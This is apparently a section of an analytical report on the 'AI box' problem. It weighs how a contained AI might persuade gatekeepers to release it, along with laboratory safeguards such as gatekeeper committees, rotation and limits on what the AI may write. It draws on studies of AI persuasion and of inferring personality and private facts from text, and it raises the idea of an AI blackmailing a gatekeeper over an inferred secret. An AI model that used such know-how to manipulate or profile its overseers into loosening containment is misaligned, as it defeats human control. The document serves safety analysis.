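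A laboratory could also feed the AI false clues. Several people might type under one name, or a gatekeeper might mention an invented daughter. One LessWrong commenter argues that an AI unsure how much of its information was genuine would find the useful part scarce and noisy. The laboratory could also spread the conversations over several copies of the AI that shared no memory, so none could build on what another had learned. Another participant suggests that the copies could get round this by working out what the others would say. That might help them coordinate, but it would not tell them what the gatekeeper had said to the others.

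These measures make it harder for an AI to learn about the gatekeeper from the conversation. They do little against an AI that already has years of the gatekeeper's private messages, and they get in the way of useful work, since a person who wants help with a problem has to describe it. A laboratory could reduce the second problem by having one person ask the questions and giving someone else the power to release the AI.

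### More than one gatekeeper

Yudkowsky suggested testing committees of gatekeepers, including one whose members must all agree to release the AI and one in which a majority is enough. The probability of release depends heavily on the rule. Suppose the AI talks to three gatekeepers and each would yield with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If all three must agree, the probability of release is 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or 0.001. If two are enough, it is 0.028. If any one of them can open the box alone, the AI stays in only when all three hold out, so the probability of release is 1 − 0.9<sup>3</sup>, or 0.271.

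Adding gatekeepers can therefore make a box a hundred times safer or nearly three times more dangerous. A laboratory might have the dangerous arrangement without realizing it. In another committee Yudkowsky suggested, members are allowed to release the AI only together, but each is physically able to do it alone. If the AI can speak to them privately, it needs to persuade only one member to break the rule, so the laboratory would need a lock that requires three keys.

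Rotation raises the same problem. Frequent changes leave the AI less time to study or befriend each gatekeeper, but they also expose more people to it. If 30 gatekeepers take turns, and each can open the box alone and has a 10 percent chance of yielding, the chance of release is 96 percent. To be safer than one permanent gatekeeper with a 10 percent chance of yielding, the rotation would have to cut each person's chance to below about 0.35 percent.

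The figure of 0.001 holds only if the three gatekeepers decide independently, which is hard to guarantee when one AI talks to all of them. It can use what it learns from the first gatekeeper on the second, especially if the laboratory has hired similar people and trained them the same way. It can also use one gatekeeper to persuade another. Fransen and colleagues note that people resist persuasion partly by thinking of others who share their view, which becomes harder once the AI has persuaded a trusted colleague. A real emergency outside the laboratory could also weaken everyone's resolve at once.

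Requiring all three gatekeepers to agree protects much less if they share even a small weakness. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the AI finds an argument that persuades all three, and that otherwise each yields independently with a probability of about 0.053, which keeps each person's overall chance of yielding at 0.1. The probability that all three agree to release the AI is then about 0.05, fifty times the 0.001 for fully independent gatekeepers. If any one gatekeeper can release the AI, the shared weakness lowers the risk from 0.271 to about 0.19, because the failures tend to coincide.

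Committees should therefore work best against the kind of persuasion the rejoinder describes. If three gatekeepers each have a different weakness, the AI must find all three, and an appeal that wins over one person may alarm the other two. A laboratory could make this more likely by choosing people with different backgrounds and having all of them read every conversation. A commenter in *AI box* suggests that gatekeepers would answer differently if they knew the public would scrutinize their replies. But if the AI relies on arguments that work on almost anyone, three gatekeepers may be little better than one.

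One LessWrong contributor would go further and keep the committee away from the AI. The person who talks to the AI would have no power to release anything and could give the committee only a brief statement, which the members could pass on only if they all approved it. Drugs would impair the memories of both the talker and the committee so that nobody could act on the AI's suggestions later. Even without the drugs, the AI would have to persuade people it had never observed, through someone else's summary, and could not adjust its message to their reactions.

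However, anyone who can change these rules is also a gatekeeper. If a director can waive the three-key requirement, the AI needs to persuade only the director or someone the director trusts.

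## The case that AI persuades by argument and information, whoever is listening

A gatekeeper with no particular weakness might still release the AI because it gave them reasons that seemed good. On this third view, the gatekeeper may well be at risk, but not mainly because the AI has a psychological profile of them.

### True reasons as a lower bound

Damon Binder argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* (2026) that the easiest way to get someone to do something is to convince them that it is in their interests, which is easiest when it's true. Binder objects to the picture of persuasion as a "dark art" in which a charismatic person finds the right words. An AI could be superhumanly good at finding actions that benefit both itself and the other person, and at presenting true evidence of the benefit. Binder concludes that this kind of persuasion sets a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could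 be. An AI that could also lie, flatter and threaten would be at least as persuasive, since it could always choose not to use those methods.

The title refers to traders who stand ready to buy and sell shares and who keep the small difference between the two prices. Everyone gains because buyers and sellers no longer have to find each other. Binder's human example is Lyndon Johnson, who as Democratic leader in the US Senate treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades. Johnson learned which senators wanted a different committee, which needed campaign money and which only needed to be seen voting a particular way. Many of them dealt with him even though they disliked and distrusted him.

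The listener does matter in this account. Johnson had to know a lot about each senator, and Binder expects an AI to learn each person's preferences and tailor its case to them. But a senator who wants a seat on a better committee has no reason to hide it, and Binder expects people to tell an AI more and more about what they want once it is known for solving their problems.

A boxed AI would find Johnson's method difficult, because it can arrange few trades if it talks to only one person. It could still offer its own expertise. Binder also describes how honest deals could let an AI become too powerful. Anyone who refuses a deal loses its benefits and does almost nothing to stop everyone else from accepting. A lone gatekeeper has more reason to refuse, because one refusal keeps the AI boxed. That reason would weaken if several laboratories had boxed AIs and each gatekeeper expected another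 to give in first.

The lower bound is less useful for judging a dangerous AI. If releasing it would be a disaster, a full and honest account would not show that release was in the gatekeeper's interest, so the AI would have to leave something out, though it might not have to say anything false. David Rand, a Cornell researcher who has run several experiments on AI persuasion, warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission".

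### AI against expert human persuaders

The best evidence that AI can persuade better than skilled people by supplying information comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Its four experiments ran from October 2025 to May 2026 and covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated one of ten British policy proposals, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. The researchers told the AI models to persuade by providing information, the approach that had worked best in their earlier experiments with 76,977 people.

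The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to four world debating champions. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion, compared with a neutral chat, and the AI's lead over that group.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on views | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
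| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, and choice of the issues | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers also estimated how persuasive each person in the first four groups was. The most persuasive, a coached debater, moved people by 9.9 points, while the AI moved them by 13.9.

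The coaching tool let debaters read the instructions of the AI that had beaten them and talk to it. They could also see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. They improved by 1.0 point, which could easily have been chance.

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies made much more difference. Without limits, its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). A laboratory could impose the same limits on a boxed AI, but the gatekeeper would still face a persuader as good as a coached champion debater.

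The unconstrained AI's lead over humans held on all ten issues. It was also statistically significant in 45 of 49 participant groups defined by demographic, political or psychological characteristics. This fits the view that the AI's methods work on almost anyone, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from tailoring. The AI's average lead among anxious people, for example, doesn't show whether a message written for them would have done better. The lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, which is mildly encouraging for gatekeepers, who would presumably know a lot about AI boxes.

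The fourth experiment measured actual donations. Participants talked with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. But participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, so the facts may not explain the whole difference.

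An AI can therefore get people to act as well as to agree. But someone who gives a few pence to a children's charity breaks no rule and has almost nothing to lose. The paper also cites earlier research in which conversations packed with information were less effective at moving people to political action. An AI that relies on information might be better at getting a gatekeeper to agree with it than at getting them to open the box.

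Most of the change in opinion faded. In September 2026, a median of ten months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants in the first three experiments for their views again, and 2,782 replied. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

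This fading helps a gatekeeper only if the delay before release is long. If the AI's effect had faded at a constant rate, it would have halved about every 3.6 months, and a week's delay would have left 96 percent of it. Nobody measured the effect in between, so it may have faded much faster at first. A boxed AI could also renew its effect by talking to the gatekeeper again.

The models in these experiments included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. AI companies have since released stronger models, so AI's lead over elite debaters may now be larger than the 4.6 points measured.

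### The number of claims

The researchers attribute the AI's lead to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. The unconstrained AI made about 37, and the constrained AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average effect. The relationship was logarithmic, so going from 5 claims to 10 helped about as much as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no significant difference between humans and AI.

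Participants' ratings also support this view. When the researchers constrained the AI, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, while ratings of how well it had understood them fell by about 7. Human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, their partner's values or open questions did no better than those who relied on facts.

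The experiment does not prove that the number of claims is what matters, because constraining the AI also changed the length and speed of its messages. The paper suggests that the slower pace may have given people more time to think of objections.

The number of claims alone also doesn't explain how well the coached debaters did. Coaching raised their claims per conversation by about 1.6, or 54 percent, which implies a total of between four and five. They still did as well as a constrained AI that made 12, so they probably had some other advantage, such as choosing their claims better.

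False claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true ones, so "persuasion by information" includes persuasion by misinformation. People were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied when more of the claims were false (r = 0.05). A laboratory could have someone check the AI's claims before the gatekeeper reads them, which would also slow the conversation.

### What made AI effective against conspiracy beliefs

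An earlier experiment suggested that facts can change beliefs that many psychologists had thought were resistant to evidence. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. A language model then argued against the theory. Belief fell by an unusually large amount, and the effect had not changed substantially two months later.

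The three researchers have since tried to find out why. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, report two new experiments with 2,193 American adults. In the first, a GPT-4 model that argued much as the original one had reduced belief from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 100-point scale, a fall of 10.9 points. The researchers then changed one feature at a time:

- When they told participants in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points.
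- When they presented the conversation as a debate, it fell by 11.9.
- When they told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them, it fell by 11.6.
- When they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it fell by only 3.8.

Only the last of these differed clearly from the original version, though the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points. Without evidence, the AI used analogies, stories and appeals to emotion. In 91 percent of its opening messages, it asked participants to think about people affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. It built as much rapport as the original version but had about a third of the effect.

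This counts against the view that an AI would win by finding the right emotional appeal. But the AI knew nothing about these people's personalities, so a defender of the rejoinder could say it was guessing which appeal to use. The instruction also removed several things at once, including specific facts, cited sources and reasoning, so the experiment does not show which mattered most.

The second experiment used GPT-5.2 and tested whether the AI needed a conversation to persuade people. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full dialogue, 11.8 after a single message and 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. Subtracting that 1.4-point drop from both results, the single message had about 79 percent of the dialogue's effect. The AI could therefore achieve most of the effect without seeing any reaction to its arguments, although the rejoinder depends on such reactions.

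The effect also did not depend on people deferring to a machine. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found no sign that the AI was less persuasive when they called it an expert and implied it was human. They suggest that a person who could produce the same facts as calmly would be as persuasive, but doubt that many people could.

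In all these experiments, the AI personalized its answers to the reasons each person had given, without psychological targeting. If someone doubted the Moon landings because the flag seemed to be flying, the AI could explain that a horizontal rod held it out. That answer would suit an anxious introvert and a cheerful extravert equally well, provided both had mentioned the flag. Two people with identical personalities would need different answers if their reasons differed.

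The results of *Just the Facts* suggest that an AI could go a long way toward persuading a gatekeeper by asking why the box should stay shut and then answering the reasons given, though the paper did not test a stock rebuttal for comparison. The AI would have less to respond to if the gatekeeper never explained.

The experiments also offer a hint about training gatekeepers. People who said they had heard many arguments against their theory changed their minds roughly as much as anyone else. Those who had found the earlier arguments weak changed their minds somewhat less. The researchers did not assign people to hear weak arguments, so some in this second group may have been more stubborn to begin with.

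One result seems to contradict the claim-density explanation. When Costello and colleagues asked the AI to be brief, it used about half as many words and made 18 claims per conversation instead of 26. Belief fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than with the longer messages, though the difference was not significant.

The two sets of results are barely compatible. In the policy experiments, cutting the AI's claims from 37 to 12 reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. The conspiracy experiment's cut from 26 to 18 is about a third as large on a logarithmic scale, so it should reduce the effect by roughly 1.5 points. That experiment could not reliably detect such a small drop, and a drop of that size is at the very edge of its margin of error. Costello and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the right counterevidence matters more than the amount.

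### What worked on voters

Rand and Pennycook also worked on *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), in which people in three countries talked with an AI that supported one of two leading candidates. The AI usually had information on which candidate the person preferred and how strongly, how likely they were to vote, which issue they cared about and what they had written about it. Like a gatekeeper, participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

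The researchers measured preference between the two candidates on a 100-point scale. After the conversations, Americans who had talked with a pro-Trump AI differed by 2.9 points from those who had talked with a pro-Harris AI. The equivalent gap was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. Because the two AIs in each country argued for opposing candidates, each probably moved people by less than the full gap. In the United States, about a third of the effect remained after 41 days.

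The subject mattered a great deal. In a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics, the gap was 22.7 points among people who did not already hold extreme views. Most Americans had presumably already made up their minds about Donald Trump, while fewer had settled views on psychedelics. A gatekeeper's commitment to keeping the AI boxed would probably be firm, like most opinions of Trump, but their opinion of a new AI's character might be much easier to change.

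In the first American results from *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, the AI had larger effects when it was polite, used evidence and personalized its replies. This was only a correlation. In the reviews published with the article, referees Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu pointed out that the researchers had told the AI to argue in much this way, and another referee asked for an experiment that assigned strategies at random.

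When researchers in the Canadian and Polish experiments told the AI to avoid facts and reasoned argument, the gap between the two sides shrank by 5.9 points in Canada and 7.7 in Poland, to about 4 and 2 points. This is the study's clearest evidence about what made the AI persuasive, and it agrees with the conspiracy experiments. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the chatbots were just as persuasive when they were wrong.

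In Poland, the researchers also tested an AI that received no information about the voter and was told to give broadly appealing reasons without adapting to the person's replies. The gap was 1.6 points smaller with this AI, which was not a significant difference. But the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a 6.0-point decrease to a 2.9-point increase, so personalization might have contributed nothing or more than half of the effect. Even the personalized AI had no personality profile, so the comparison concerns only stated opinions and reasons.

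### Many claims, or the one that fits

Defenders of the rejoinder can reasonably reply that an AI that makes many claims may succeed because one of them happens to suit the listener. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* lists this as one of three possible explanations for the effect of claim density. The others are that every claim adds a little, and that people take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. According to the paper, its data cannot distinguish between the three.

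Suppose that each claim has an independent 5 percent chance of moving a particular person. The chance that at least one of *n* claims does so is 1 − 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 46 percent for 12 claims and 85 percent for 37. An AI that knew the person perfectly would need only one claim. If persuasion worked this way, the average results would hide the differences between people that the rejoinder relies on, and an AI that didn't know the listener would make up for it by saying more.

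If this is right, a profile should help most when the AI can't say much. Researchers could test that by comparing two AIs limited to short messages, one with profiles and one without. If the profiles made no difference, the other two explanations would look more likely.

However, the reply also implies that an AI able to try 37 claims in 15 minutes may not need to know which one will work. It would still exploit a difference between people, but without studying its gatekeeper first. Hiding the gatekeeper's identity would then do little good by itself, so a laboratory would also have to limit how much the AI could write.

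The disagreement between the three views therefore depends on three questions that researchers can at least partly answer. How much does a person's text reveal about them? Does a profile help an AI write a more persuasive message than it could without one? And how much more persuasive could an AI be with a profile far better than any that exists today?

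## How accurately personality can be read from text and online behaviour

An AI that tailors its appeals to a gatekeeper must first learn what the gatekeeper is like. Since 2005, researchers have tested how well software can estimate personality from what people write and do online. The software's estimates usually correlate with people's Big Five questionnaire scores at 0.2 to 0.5, which is accurate enough to reveal a lot about a large group but not to assess any one member reliably.

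### From Facebook Likes to personality scores

Several influential studies relied on myPersonality, a Facebook app that gave people psychological tests and let them donate their Facebook data to research. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) used data from 58,466 of the app's American users to predict personality from their Likes, the bands, films, brands and other pages they had liked on Facebook. Users had an average of 170 Likes.

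The researchers began with a table that had a row for each person and a column for each of 55,814 Likes. A cell contained a 1 if the person had liked that thing and a 0 otherwise. About 99.7 percent of the cells were zeros, which made the table hard to use directly. The researchers therefore compressed it with singular value decomposition, which finds patterns of Likes that tend to occur together. One pattern might combine heavy metal bands with horror films. Each person then had 100 scores, one for each pattern, instead of 55,814 ones and zeros.

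The last step was regression, which finds the weights that best convert those 100 scores into a questionnaire result:

estimated trait = α + β<sub>1</sub>C<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>C<sub>2</sub> + … + β<sub>100</sub>C<sub>100</sub>

C<sub>1</sub> to C<sub>100</sub> are a person's scores on the patterns. A computer fits α and the βs to data from people whose questionnaire results are known. A formula with 100 adjustable weights can also fit coincidences in the data, so it needs testing on other people. Kosinski and colleagues fitted theirs to nine tenths of the sample and tested it on the remaining tenth, then repeated this until every tenth had been the test group.

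The estimates correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and at most 0.30 for the other three traits. Some of the clues were things people would be unlikely to think of hiding. For example, liking curly fries was among the best predictors of a high score on an intelligence test, although the two have no obvious connection.

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), a study led by Wu Youyou, compared this kind of software with people. In a sample of 86,220 volunteers, the software's estimates from Likes correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.56. Estimates from Facebook friends who filled in a questionnaire about the same people correlated at 0.49. The researchers corrected both figures for measurement error in the questionnaires, which raised them.

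According to the University of Cambridge, the software needed 10 Likes to judge someone's personality better than a work colleague did, 70 to beat a friend or flatmate, 150 to beat a parent or sibling and 300 to beat a spouse. The average user had about 227 Likes, so the software would typically have beaten a parent but not a spouse.

This seems to support the rejoinder, since software that was simple by today's standards could judge people better than their colleagues did. But the researchers had fitted the software to thousands of questionnaire results, and the friends and spouses had no such training. A spouse also knows things that a Big Five questionnaire doesn't cover, such as which relative their partner can never refuse, and a persuader might find that more useful than a precise extraversion score.

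### From words to personality scores

A boxed AI is more likely to have its gatekeeper's words than their Likes. In *Personality, Gender, and Age in the Language of Social Media* (2013), Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues analysed the Facebook messages of 75,000 volunteers. Earlier researchers had mostly counted words in categories chosen beforehand, such as family or positive emotion. Schwartz and colleagues had a computer search for any word, phrase or topic that distinguished one kind of person from another. Extraverts wrote more about parties, introverts wrote more about computers and reading, and neurotic people used the phrase "sick of" more often. Personality estimates based on this language correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.31 to 0.42, depending on the trait, compared with 0.21 to 0.29 for estimates based on the older word categories.

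Park, Schwartz and colleagues refined the method in *Automatic Personality Assessment Through Social Media Language* (2014). For each of 24,530 words and phrases, their software recorded both whether a person had used it and how often. It also measured how much the person wrote about each of 2,000 topics, which were clusters of words that tended to appear in the same messages. They compressed the resulting 51,060 numbers per person to 5,106 and used regression to turn these into trait scores.

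Park and colleagues fitted the formula to 66,732 people and tested it on 4,824 others. The correlations ranged from 0.35 for agreeableness and neuroticism to 0.43 for openness, and averaged 0.38. Ratings by Facebook friends had an average correlation of 0.32, but those friends had answered only two questions per trait. Ratings by people who know someone well usually have correlations between 0.40 and 0.60.

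Some other studies report much better results, but many are hard to trust. Novikov, Mararitsa and Nozdrachev (2021), in *Inferred vs traditional personality assessment*, reviewed 220 papers on predicting personality from digital records. Only a fifth of the papers reported using separate data to build, adjust and test the software. Among those, the highest credible correlations with questionnaire scores were between 0.42 and 0.48, depending on the trait.

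### How a language model does it from a prompt

A language model can estimate personality without a table of Likes or a formula fitted to questionnaire results. Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, took the latest 200 status updates of each of 1,000 myPersonality users and divided them into batches of 20. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate each batch from 1 to 5 on each of the Big Five traits and to reply only with the numbers. They did this three times and averaged the ratings. The models had presumably learned from their training text how people describe anxious or outgoing characters and how such people tend to write.

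The correlation with questionnaire scores averaged 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.31 for GPT-4, and ranged from 0.22 to 0.33 for individual traits. These correlations are somewhat lower than the 0.38 Park and colleagues achieved, but they needed tens of thousands of completed questionnaires to build their software.

The models also needed little text. They reached a substantial share of their final accuracy with a single batch of 20 updates, or roughly 340 words, and for most traits the correlation was close to its maximum well before 200 updates. A boxed AI could therefore form a first impression of its gatekeeper's personality within a day. But if the same pattern held, months of further reading would improve its trait estimates only slightly.

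Language models have done worse in some later tests. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) gave GPT-4.1 Mini and models from Meta and DeepSeek transcripts of interviews in which 518 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. The highest correlation between a model's estimates and people's own scores was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and none exceeded 0.15 for any other trait. The Meta model's estimates of extraversion and neuroticism correlated with people's scores at −0.10, so they would have slightly misled a persuader who relied on them.

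Zhu and colleagues ran one model several times on the same interviews, and it gave nearly the same trait scores each time, so averaging the runs would have left most of its errors in place. They measured personality with a ten-item questionnaire, two items for each trait. Such a short test lowers the correlation any method can reach, but it would not by itself turn a positive correlation negative.

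*Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 and four small open models on student essays, Facebook updates and Reddit posts. The models had to decide only whether a text expressed a given trait, yet no combination of model and prompt was consistently reliable. The paper also describes an experiment in which 155 Czech participants wrote four short letters each. Their partners and two outside raters judged the participants' personalities better than GPT-4 did, because GPT-4 often rated people high on a trait and rarely low.

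In another experiment, researchers asked GPT-4 to rate its confidence in its personality ratings. The answers were unreliable, and asking for them made the ratings worse. An AI persuader that doesn't know which parts of its profile of the gatekeeper are wrong may choose an appeal that puts the gatekeeper off.

### When the AI can ask questions

A boxed AI could also ask its gatekeeper questions. Peters, Cerf and Matz (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions*, had 566 Americans exchange 15 messages each with GPT-4, which then rated their personalities from the transcript. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three versions of the chatbot:

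- One version had instructions to chat naturally while secretly assessing the person's Big Five traits. Its ratings correlated with questionnaire scores at an average of 0.443.
- Another had instructions only to get to know the person. Its average was 0.218.
- The third had instructions to be a helpful assistant. Its average was 0.117.

People found the secret assessment no less natural or pleasant than the ordinary getting-to-know-you conversation, so a gatekeeper might enjoy a friendly chat without noticing that the AI was assessing their personality.

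The wide gap between the versions suggests that how accurately an AI can read personality depends heavily on what it is allowed to ask. In Peters and Matz's experiment, changing the chatbot from an assistant to a secret assessor raised the average correlation by 0.33, whereas moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 raised it by only 0.04. A boxed AI that answers technical questions is most like the assistant. A laboratory could keep it that way by forbidding it to ask about the gatekeeper's life, and a colleague could easily check compliance by reading the logs. However, these conversations lasted only minutes, and nobody has measured how much an assistant would learn about the same person over several months.

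In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a list of 20 topics chosen to bring out the five traits. To assess extraversion, for example, it asked whether people would rather spend time alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. The correlations ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. With only 33 participants, these numbers are very uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.77 for extraversion and from about 0.04 to 0.64 for agreeableness.

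*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement of Human Psychology* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that language models can be useful aids under controlled conditions but cannot yet replace established psychological tests when a lot depends on the result. A persuader might settle for less accuracy than a psychologist, since a rough estimate is better than none if a wrong guess does no harm.

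### What a correlation means for one gatekeeper

Correlations are hard to interpret when the AI has only one person to judge. An easier measure is how often it would correctly place someone above or below average on a trait.

Suppose that the trait T and the AI's estimate E both follow a bell curve, with correlation r, and that both are measured in standard deviations from the average. Then T = rE + √(1 − r²)N, where N is a random error that also follows a bell curve and is independent of E. Plot each person as a point, with E on the horizontal axis and N on the vertical axis. The points are equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The AI picks the wrong half when E and T have opposite signs, which happens in two opposite wedges of the plot, each with an angle of arccos(r). Together the wedges take up arccos(r)/π of the circle. The chance of picking the correct half is therefore

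1 − arccos(r)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A coin toss would be right 50 percent of the time. The AI would be right 60 percent of the time at r = 0.3 and 69 percent at r = 0.56. The table applies the formula to the average correlations in the main studies.

| Study | Basis of the estimate | Average r | Correct half |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* | Facebook Likes | 0.56 | 69% |
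| The same study | A friend's ratings | 0.49 | 66% |
| Peters and colleagues | Chat with a secret assessor | 0.44 | 65% |
| Park and colleagues | Words in Facebook updates | 0.38 | 62% |
| Peters and Matz | Facebook updates read by GPT-4 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Peters and colleagues | Chat with a getting-to-know-you bot | 0.22 | 57% |
| Peters and colleagues | Chat with a helpful assistant | 0.12 | 54% |

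The formula agrees with direct counts of correct classifications. According to Di Cursi and colleagues, the best earlier software for judging whether a student essay shows a trait was generally right 55 to 65 percent of the time. The formula gives those percentages for correlations between about 0.16 and 0.45.

Getting a whole profile right is much harder. If the five traits were independent and the AI judged each with r = 0.3, it would place someone in the correct half on all five 8 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for guessing. At r = 0.56, it would succeed 16 percent of the time.

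An AI can be more confident about whether someone is above or below average on a trait when its estimate is extreme. If it puts someone two standard deviations above average, the chance that the person really is above average is 74 percent at r = 0.3 and 91 percent at r = 0.56. Only about one person in 44 gets an estimate that high. An advertiser with a million customers could pick out those people and ignore the rest. A boxed AI can't choose its gatekeeper, so it would gain this advantage only if the gatekeeper happened to get an extreme estimate.

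### Private facts

An AI might learn more from the facts of a gatekeeper's life than from their traits. Likes and words reveal some of these facts far more accurately than they reveal personality. Schwartz and colleagues identified people's sex from word use alone with 91.9 percent accuracy, and their estimates of age correlated with actual age at 0.84. *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles* (Matz, Menges and colleagues, 2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from Likes and status updates with a correlation of up to 0.43.

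Kosinski and colleagues also distinguished Democrats from Republicans "in 85% of cases", and gay men from straight men in 88 percent. Both figures are for pairs of people, one picked at random from each group. Given a gay man and a straight man, the software would tell which was which 88 percent of the time, but this does not mean that 88 percent of its guesses about individuals would be right.

The difference is large when a group is small. Software that correctly flagged 80 percent of gay men and wrongly flagged 20 percent of straight men would have an accuracy of roughly 88 percent on pairs. Only 4.3 percent of the men in the sample counted as gay, so about 85 percent of the men it flagged would be straight. If an AI tried to blackmail its gatekeeper over a secret inferred this way, the inference would usually be wrong.

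Language models can infer personal details from casual remarks. Someone who complains about waiting to make a "hook turn", for example, probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers turn right from the left-hand lane at some junctions. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for details such as location, income and sex. GPT-4's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time. People had supplied the correct answers by studying the users' profiles, so the test mostly covered facts that a patient human reader could also infer. Other researchers have since run a field experiment on Reddit in which language models inferred people's personal details before arguing with them.

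Facts like these can suggest an appeal more directly than a trait score can. If the AI worked out from a few remarks that the gatekeeper's daughter was seriously ill, it could offer to look for a cure, even without knowing how agreeable the gatekeeper was.

### How far to trust the measurements

A low correlation can be partly due to the questionnaire, because people don't answer it the same way each time. In Kosinski and colleagues' data, people's openness scores from two tests correlated at only 0.50. The estimate from Likes, which correlated with openness scores at 0.43, therefore predicted someone's score almost as well as an earlier score would have. But that is due as much to the questionnaire's inconsistency as to the software's accuracy. Novikov and colleagues report that when people retake a Big Five questionnaire after several weeks, the correlation is usually between 0.67 and 0.85.

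The software appears more accurate when it is checked against a better questionnaire. In the study by Park and colleagues, the average correlation was 0.34 for people who had answered 20 questions and 0.41 for people who had answered 100. The standard correction for measurement error divides the correlation by the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. With a correlation of 0.38 and a reliability of 0.75, the corrected correlation is 0.44, which raises the chance of placing a person in the correct half on a trait from 62 to 64 percent. Measurement error therefore accounts for only a small part of the software's mistakes.

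Software may also be guessing a person's age and sex and relying on the average personality of people like them. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis in which adding demographic information improved estimates of agreeableness and neuroticism. In the sample used by Peters and Matz, the difference between men and women was large enough that sex alone would have predicted neuroticism at about r = 0.20. Knowing only whether someone was in the older or younger half of the sample would have predicted conscientiousness at about r = 0.22. GPT-4's estimates, based on 200 status updates from each person, reached 0.29 for neuroticism and 0.26 for conscientiousness.

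Both GPT models also rated women higher than men on openness, conscientiousness and extraversion, although participants' own answers showed no such difference. Still, the models' scores reflected more than inferred age and sex. When Peters and Matz adjusted the scores to compare people only with others of the same sex or age group, the correlations did not change significantly.

People in most of these studies also had little reason to hide anything. They were chatting to friends on Facebook or answering an interviewer, whereas a gatekeeper would know that a possibly dangerous AI was reading every word. *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, a review of research on inferring facts such as age and ethnicity, notes that this is much harder when people withhold information or pretend to be someone else.

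Hiding a personal trait is difficult on Facebook because software can combine many weak clues. Fewer than 5 percent of the users whom Kosinski and colleagues classified as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so avoiding such pages would have protected them very little. A gatekeeper who sticks to technical questions has a better chance of hiding their personality. Novikov and colleagues found that software built on one kind of text does substantially worse on another, although it still beats chance. A method that works on Facebook posts may therefore reveal much less when applied to technical questions.

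### Why a trait score is not yet a weakness

Even a perfect Big Five profile would not show an AI how to get its gatekeeper to open the box. A trait describes how someone tends to behave across many situations, but two people with the same conscientiousness score may care about different things. One may feel bound by the laboratory's rules and the other by a promise to a dying parent, and an appeal to the promise would work only on the second.

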